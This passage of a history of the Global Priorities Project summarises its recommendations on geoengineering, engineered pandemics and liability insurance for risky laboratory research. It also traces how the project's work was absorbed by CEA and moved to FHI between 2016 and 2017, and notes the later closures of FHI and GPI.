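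Each team member then scored the remaining proposals independently and in random order, considering how hard each would be to carry out, how much good it would do and how many resources it already had. These criteria are close to the tests of tractability, scale and neglectedness in Cotton-Barratt's earlier work. The 15 proposals with the highest combined scores went forward, along with two from categories that would otherwise have been left out.

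The team studied these 17 more closely and kept six, which specialists helped to examine. It dropped a proposal for a large increase in research funding after feedback from a workshop. It also dropped a proposed agreement between scientific publishers not to print dangerous findings, partly because export controls might already serve that purpose. A World Bank fund for pandemic emergencies became a side note. That left geoengineering research, engineered pandemics and international attention.

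The appendix gives a reason for each decision but not the scores, so readers can't tell how close the decisions were. The authors acknowledged that another group might have produced different ideas. Of the ideas favoured in February, pandemic planning became a separate recommendation, and the conference events fitted the aim of attracting attention. The food prize is not among the shortlisted proposals in the appendix.

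### The three recommendations

The geoengineering proposal concerned solar radiation management, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. The authors expected governments to face strong pressure to use it. Warming follows emissions by 25 to 50 years, and about 40% of the peak concentration of carbon dioxide remains in the air a thousand years later, so cutting emissions can't lower temperatures quickly. They cited the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, who calculated about a 10% chance of an eventual 6°C of warming on a medium-high emissions path, and about a 3% chance of 10°C.

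If countries relied on a thick layer of particles to reflect sunlight and a war or pandemic stopped them from maintaining it for more than a few months, the suppressed warming would arrive very fast. Research into the method received only about $11 million in 2013, and no treaty was designed to govern it. The paper recommended that diplomats start developing rules for research, especially for outdoor tests that might cause harm across borders. It took no position on rules for deployment because experts disagreed. Some thought that rules written too early might not suit the eventual technology, while others wanted some in place before any large-scale field tests.

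According to the paper, outdoor geoengineering experiments were unlikely to threaten humanity themselves, and their benefit lay in teaching researchers more about the method and starting a process that could later govern its use. The main objection is that even discussing geoengineering may weaken the will to cut emissions. The paper described this effect as uncertain and suggested that countries publicly agree that the technology is no excuse for failing to cut emissions.

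On pandemics, the paper first presented evidence that natural disease is unlikely to cause human extinction. Of 833 recorded extinctions of plants and animals since 1500, researchers attributed only 31 to infectious disease, and none of the mammals or amphibians among them had lived worldwide. An engineered pathogen could be worse. To end humanity's prospects, it would probably have to spread very easily, kill or sterilise nearly everyone it infected, and cause no symptoms until it had travelled widely. According to the paper, making such a pathogen was close to impossible at the time but would become easier.

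Existing plans mostly dealt with natural outbreaks in a single country or region. When officials planned for a deliberate attack, they usually assumed a known disease such as smallpox. An engineered disease might appear in several places at once and resist the usual treatments, and health officials would have to work closely with security services. The Global Priorities Project therefore recommended international exercises, starting with ones in which officials talk through a scenario.

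Such exercises had influenced policy before. In 2002 the US government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every citizen, partly because an exercise had exposed poor preparation. The main difficulty is secrecy, since countries may have to reveal weaknesses in their defences. The authors suggested beginning with groups that already trust one another, such as the European Union. The exercises were the most practical of their recommendations, because they needed no new treaty and would show participants where their plans failed.

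The proposal to attract international attention was much looser. It covered a resolution at the United Nations, further reports, courses for diplomats, official representatives for future generations and a UN office for existential risk. It included several ideas from the shortlist. The argument for starting early was that diplomacy is slow. Experts recognised climate change as a serious risk in the 1950s, but governments did not set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change until 1988.

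The paper acknowledged that every one of these measures might succeed and still have no tangible result, and that risks might fall substantially without the UN. A weak office could even do harm by letting other departments feel that the future was no longer their concern. Countries had also tended to act on major threats after a shared trauma, which in this case might come too late. Even so, the paper argued that the effort could be worthwhile if it persuaded even one senior person to make preventing extinction their mission. That is possible, but it does little to help a ministry choose between a resolution, a course and a new office.

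### Making laboratories pay for risk

One of the 17 shortlisted proposals, which GPP had already developed separately, would require laboratories to insure against the harm their most dangerous research might do. The team left it out of the Finnish report because it mainly concerned biologists and because a US advisory process on the subject had just closed. The 2014 brief had mentioned the idea, and Cotton-Barratt set out its basic advantages and problems in a short note. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) followed as a working paper in March 2016, and the journal Health Security published the finished version in August 2017.

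The proposal responded to a dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. After the bird flu experiments on ferrets, the US government paused funding for some of this work and asked the firm Gryphon Scientific to weigh the risks against the benefits. Gryphon put numbers on the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words.

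Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, argued that funders could avoid comparing risks and benefits directly. An accident must go through several steps to become a pandemic, and analysts can estimate how likely each step is from laboratory records and models of disease, but nobody can list in advance what an experiment might discover. They proposed that an independent assessor estimate the expected damage in money and that funders add it to the cost of the project. Scientists would then judge whether the research was worth its full cost, much as they already judge grant applications.

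At present other people bear most of that cost. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England through badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and consumers paid. Cotton-Barratt explained in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance*, that conscience is not a sufficient substitute for liability, because a researcher whose mistake killed 500 million people could not feel 100 million times worse than one whose mistake killed five.

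The authors described two ways to set the price. In the first, the law would make laboratories liable for accidents even without negligence and require them to buy insurance. The requirement matters because no university could pay for a pandemic, and an institution that would go bankrupt anyway has little reason to worry about larger losses. In the second, a public body would assess the risk and charge the laboratory directly, as a carbon tax charges polluters.

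An example with invented numbers shows how the price would work. Suppose an experiment costs $1 million and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is:

$1 trillion / 100,000 = $10 million

The full cost of the risky experiment is therefore $11 million. A safe experiment costing $2 million would look twice as expensive in an ordinary grant round, but it costs less than a fifth as much once the full cost of the risky one is counted.

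The most serious objection is that no insurer could cover such a loss. The authors replied that the law could cap the liability, and that a high enough cap would still make laboratories more careful. Cotton-Barratt told Wiblin and Harris that cover might reach tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, while a very bad pandemic could cost trillions. The level of the cap makes a large difference. Suppose new equipment would make the accident ten times less likely and cost $500,000. Leaving out the insurer's own costs and profit, the laboratory would pay:

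| Cap on liability | Charge without the equipment | Charge with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| $100 billion | $1 million | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| $10 billion | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

With a cap of $10 billion, the laboratory would lose money by buying the equipment, even though the equipment would prevent $9 million of expected damage. A public charge avoids this problem because nobody has to promise a payout.

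American nuclear power is a partial precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy as much insurance as they could get on the market, and the current version requires them to share more than $10 billion of further costs. But they do not have to set that money aside in advance, so the whole industry carries a large uninsured risk. Farquhar and colleagues thought catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a disaster happens, might be safer.

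Insurers might also refuse because the risk is hard to model and the market would be small. The authors pointed out that insurers already cover terrorism, and suggested that governments could subsidise risk models. But Cotton-Barratt acknowledged in the interview that existing estimates for these experiments differed by a few orders of magnitude. A charge based on them could be trivial or large enough to stop the work.

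The paper offered practical answers to several other objections. If the fear of higher premiums discouraged laboratories from reporting accidents, the law could forbid insurers to raise premiums after a report. If insurance made researchers careless, a large excess would leave them with part of the loss. Governments could increase research budgets to cover the new expense, and limit the paperwork by starting with the experiments under the US funding pause.

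Research might instead move to countries without such rules. The authors expected many scientists to prefer staying at leading laboratories, and suggested that top journals could require proof of insurance. But journals had been reluctant to police research. The authors themselves cited a 2012 survey of 127 life science journals, none of which reported rejecting a paper on security grounds.

Deliberate misuse is harder to insure against than accidents. If terrorists used a published method to make a virus, a court would struggle to decide how much blame belonged to the researchers who published it. Gryphon Scientific had concluded that the security risks looked at least as large as the risk of accidents, so an insurance scheme might leave half the total risk or more uncovered. A public charge could cover misuse, but officials would have to estimate the risk with poor evidence and under political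 pressure, without an insurer's financial incentive to be accurate.

In the working paper, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues declined to choose between the two versions. They also left open who should receive the money from a public charge, and whether countries should share it, since a pandemic would affect them all. Two years later, when Wiblin asked whether people abroad could sue a British laboratory, Cotton-Barratt said he didn't know and that the idea was still preliminary.

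## Why the project was wound down and where its work went, 2016–2017

The Global Priorities Project (GPP) no longer existed when the insurance paper appeared in a journal in August 2017. GPP had lost its separate management in July 2016, CEA had decided late that year not to expand its policy work, and that work had moved to FHI early in 2017. CEA gave different reasons at each stage, and only some were specific to GPP.

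### The merger of July 2016

Until mid-2016 CEA was a federation of five largely independent teams: GPP; 80,000 Hours; Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities; Effective Altruism Outreach, which worked on building the movement; and a central team that ran shared operations. In July the trustees put all of these except 80,000 Hours under one management. Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and CEA trustee, became chief executive and explained the decision in *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* (2016).

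CEA had chosen the federal structure so that separate organisations could try different approaches and speak to different audiences, and so that donors could fund only the ones they liked. By 2016 MacAskill thought these arguments had weakened. People referred to CEA as a single organisation anyway, money and recruits were easier to find, and projects seemed easier to expand or shrink inside one body.

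The federation also caused problems. Two teams both supported local effective altruism groups, which confused staff and donors. A committee of the teams' leaders handled decisions that affected everyone, a process MacAskill described as often slow, bureaucratic and unnecessarily complicated. The timing was partly luck, because publicity for his book had died down and the university had reduced his teaching, so he had time to run CEA.

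Little of this was about GPP. MacAskill's example of overlap involved Giving What We Can and Effective Altruism Outreach, and he named no team that duplicated GPP's work. GPP had to take part in the slow joint decisions like the other teams, but simpler management would have solved that problem without breaking up the project.

The merger nevertheless split GPP's two strands into separate teams in a new Special Projects Division, alongside a third team that advised wealthy donors. Farquhar continued to work on policy. The other strand, now called "fundamentals research", covered cause prioritisation and "crucial considerations", meaning ideas that could radically change how people evaluate their options. MacAskill gave no separate reason for the split, but GPP's leaders had accepted the previous autumn that the two kinds of work did not need to share an organisation.

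MacAskill wrote that CEA was "reasonably likely to deprioritise or discontinue the GPP label". He thought the policy work had had some significant success, but said recent developments in British politics had left plans for it in flux, and that CEA might do "considerably more or considerably less policy work". He did not say which developments he meant, and CEA did not mention politics when it explained its decision later in the year.

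### The decision not to expand policy work

Over the following months, Farquhar worked on policy with Ord. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) considered various ways to expand this work and decided against all of them for the time being. In its appeal for 2017, CEA put the chance of an expansion during the year at 40% and gave three reasons for holding back: it was unclear how to scale the work up, CEA might be the wrong organisation for some of it, and CEA believed it could get most of the value by waiting for good opportunities and responding to them.

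GPP's history supports the first reason. In 2015 the founders planned to test several routes to influence and then concentrate on the best, but they never settled on one, so CEA had no proven model to expand. The history also gives some support to the third reason. GPP's best-documented policy work came from an invitation to write for the chief scientist, a parliamentary inquiry that others had started and a commission from the Finnish government. But GPP believed that its 2014 brief had led to the chief scientist's invitation. If so, a team that only responds to opportunities may get fewer of them.

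CEA did not say which parts of the work belonged elsewhere. It remained open to expanding if the right person or opportunity came along.

A lack of money had limited GPP's growth in 2015, but CEA did not give this as a reason for winding the project down in 2016. MacAskill had said in July that funding was much easier to get. CEA wanted at least £2.5 million (about $3.1 million) for 2017, and its fundraising drive had brought in $2 million by the end of January, with a large grant application still to come. CEA published nothing connecting this gap with the future of its policy work.

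In a list of mistakes in the same appeal, CEA wrote that GPP had been "insufficiently focused, leading to fragmented attention and an unclear medium-term trajectory". CEA gave no examples. The founders had worried about GPP's breadth from early on, and CEA admitted that it had spread its own resources across too many projects. The criticism of GPP is credible because CEA made it while asking donors for money, when it had reason to play down its failures.

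### The move to the Future of Humanity Institute

In January 2017, the division had narrowing its research projects as one of its top priorities for the year. Will MacAskill announced in his monthly update to supporters that Farquhar was "moving across the hall" to FHI, where he would keep working on policy for existential and technological risks.

A month later, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) dissolved the Special Projects Division, which had existed for about seven months. Tara Mac Aulay, CEA's chief operating officer, announced this in *CEA update, February 2017*. CEA would now focus on developing and strengthening the effective altruism community, and it put its remaining teams into a single division. It stopped advising wealthy donors and passed some of that work to Founders Pledge, a charity that asks entrepreneurs to commit part of their proceeds to good causes. The fundamentals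 team would operate independently, sponsored by CEA. CEA's policy work on existential and technological risks went to FHI.

Mac Aulay explained at some length that CEA had given up advising donors because the team had moved less money than expected and its expertise overlapped with GiveWell's. On policy, she referred readers to the year-end appeal, which had explained only why CEA would not expand that work. CEA could still have kept a small team that responded to opportunities. By February, however, it had decided more firmly to narrow its purpose. *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* later described FHI as "a more natural home" for the policy work and said the move had allowed CEA to focus on other projects.

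CEA had also advised the Department for International Development on cost-effectiveness, a subject outside existential and technological risk. Ord seems to have done much of this work. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* reported that he had been meeting senior decision-makers at the department to help them use ideas from effective altruism in setting priorities. FHI's quarterly updates for 2017 do not mention the department, so it is unclear whether the advice continued after the transfer.

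### When the project ended

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) describes the end of GPP in two ways in its timeline, *Our history*. Under 2014, it writes that GPP "merged back into CEA in 2016". Under 2016, it writes that it discontinued the project and merged it into FHI and the fundamentals team. Both entries compress the sequence of events, in which CEA absorbed GPP in July 2016 and the policy work moved to FHI only in early 2017.

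The Finnish-funded report of 2017 still carried GPP's name, although the organisation no longer existed. The ideas in the report came from workshops in February and June 2016, before the merger, which probably explains why it kept the name. The university credited the report to FHI, while CEA counted it among its own achievements for 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) explained in its first-quarter update that the work had begun at GPP, "whose policy work has now joined FHI".

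GPP therefore ended as a separate organisation in July 2016. Its policy work stayed at CEA and continued to appear under GPP's name until early 2017, so that is a better date for the end of the project.

### Failure, merger or handover

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) does not appear to have published a separate post-mortem of GPP. The surviving explanations come mostly from progress reports and appeals to donors, which are poor sources for a frank assessment. The late 2016 appeal comes closest to a post-mortem, with a short discussion of policy and one sentence about focus. A year later, CEA acknowledged that it had sometimes moved on to new projects before properly explaining its thinking about existing ones, and that it had communicated some restructuring plans badly to its own staff, causing stress and lost productivity.

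"Merger" is accurate for July 2016, but it wrongly suggests that the project carried on inside a larger body. GPP's two halves became separate teams at once and soon had separate homes. GPP can fairly be called a failure in a limited sense. It had set out to find a model worth building on, but after almost three years CEA could not see how to enlarge the policy work and thought the project's direction had been unclear. CEA was judging GPP as an organisation, and still believed that the policy work itself might have had a significant impact. FHI was willing to take that work on.

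"Handover" best describes what happened to the policy work. FHI had co-run GPP from the start and already employed Cotton-Barratt. In its review of 2016, FHI listed the joint project's evidence to Parliament among its own dealings with governments. Farquhar is the only person whom either organisation named as moving with the work, and he moved across a corridor. CEA's change of purpose prompted the handover, and because GPP had not settled on a model, there was little reason to keep it going separately.

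### Policy work at FHI

GPP's work was a small addition to a larger programme at FHI, which was already building up its policy staff. In 2016 FHI hired Miles Brundage to work on AI policy and Piers Millett, a former acting head of the United Nations unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. The institute grew by a third that year, to about 24 people including associates and support staff.

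Farquhar became a project manager responsible for external relations, according to *Seb Farquhar*, a profile on the effective altruism movement's main website. He kept working with the Finnish government. By mid-2017, three working groups were drafting a white paper on pandemic preparedness, awareness of existential risk and geoengineering, the subjects of the report's three recommendations. He also took part in a workshop on the misuse of AI and contributed to a technical report on AI and security.

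Only about six months after his move from CEA, the Future of Humanity Institute announced in its *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* that he was leaving to do a doctorate at Oxford, though he expected to keep collaborating closely. FHI's two remaining updates for 2017 do not mention the white paper.

The most prominent follow-up came in the third quarter, when Finland's president, Sauli Niinistö, spoke at the UN General Assembly about the importance of international efforts to reduce biological risks. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) said that he had done so "following FHI's advice on the subject area". Finland had paid for the report, and FHI had continued to work with its government, but "following" could mean that the advice led to the passage in the speech or only that it came first. The speech also fell far short of the international exercises for engineered pandemics that the report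 had recommended.

Bowerman, who had led much of the early work in Whitehall, left FHI in the same quarter for a pilot project to help the US government make better decisions about AI. Cotton-Barratt stayed, and by autumn he was planning training for researchers. He had organised a workshop on what people could do quickly if AI advanced much faster than expected, which applied his 2015 argument about preparing for AI to arrive early.

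At the end of 2017, FHI launched a Governance of AI Program under Bostrom and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist from Yale. Four FHI researchers also went to the annual Biological Weapons Convention meeting in Geneva, where the institute held an event on global catastrophic biological risks. GPP had worked on both subjects, but FHI did not attribute either activity to GPP. FHI had been recruiting specialists in both fields before it took on GPP's policy work, so it would probably have pursued them anyway.

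### Research on priorities at CEA

The other half of GPP stayed at CEA longer and changed more. Stefan Schubert was the fundamentals team's only full-time researcher until Max Dalton joined in October 2016. Cotton-Barratt and three others worked part time. The team and the rest of the division produced a map of nearly 200 concepts used in effective altruism research.

Some of the team's work continued GPP's earlier interests. Ben Garfinkel was writing a paper with a simple mathematical model of two opposite patterns, the exponential improvement of technologies such as computer chips and the exponential fall in returns to research in fields such as drug discovery. Amanda Askell was comparing the value of gathering information with the value of helping directly. Dalton, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt were building quantitative models for comparing causes. CEA said it was too early to judge the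 work, and acknowledged that it had launched several research teams in five years with mixed results.

The February 2017 plan was for the team to operate independently, with Cotton-Barratt directing its research part time. That arrangement ended in May, when CEA fully merged the team with the rest of the organisation. By December the team consisted of Dalton and Schubert, with Cotton-Barratt advising from FHI. Garfinkel was by then working on AI governance at FHI.

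The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) concluded that the exploratory research had been somewhat useful but that the team could not reliably come up with important new considerations. The team turned to explaining existing ideas through profiles of particular causes and a rewritten introduction to effective altruism. CEA did not mention the quantitative models in its account of the year.

It admitted that the team's research agenda in early 2017 was not focused enough, which it said was part of the reason for the merger in May. CEA had made almost the same complaint about GPP. The problem persisted after research and policy had separated, so GPP's attempt to do both can't have been the only cause.

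### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) began as a separate plan from the Global Priorities Project (GPP), though the two are easy to confuse because both were in Oxford, studied how to do the most good, and were started with CEA's help. In the post that announced the break-up of GPP, MacAskill described a proposed Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism, which would study the subject within philosophy and economics and publish in academic journals.

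Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, was to lead the institute's research. Michelle Hutchinson, who had been running Giving What We Can, handled the grant applications while based at CEA. FHI hired MacAskill and Greaves to set up the institute, and one donor offered to pay MacAskill's salary for five years. A university fund then awarded a grant covering Hutchinson's salary for two years, and the project moved out of CEA and into the university.

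By December 2017 the planned institute had become GPI, and CEA described it as part of the university. The EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* dates its formal start to January 2018 and lists its initial funding as a £2 million grant from Open Philanthropy and a promise of the same amount from two private donors. Together these sums were about eighteen times GPP's 2016 budget, although they were presumably meant to last several years.

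GPI resembled the academic body that GPP's founders had considered turning their project into in 2015, but it had different leaders and lacked GPP's policy consultancy. The two shared some interests. The publications listed in the institute's *History of GPI* include a paper by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt on moral uncertainty and one by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, a question close to the one behind the 2014 brief's $200 billion estimate.

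Both Oxford institutes have since closed. The university's philosophy faculty shut FHI on 16 April 2024, after 19 years, the Oxford Times reported. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI 'Existential Risk' Research Shuts Down*, FHI blamed growing "administrative headwinds" within the faculty, which had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, a former FHI researcher, wrote a long retrospective, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he called an epitaph and warned would be neither unbiased nor complete. In it he gives one side of the dispute, attributing the institute's decline to "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy".

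GPI closed at the end of July 2025. Over seven years, it had held 20 academic workshops and trained young economists. Its history page gives no reason for the closure. The institute left its research agendas online and expected other researchers to continue many of its lines of work.
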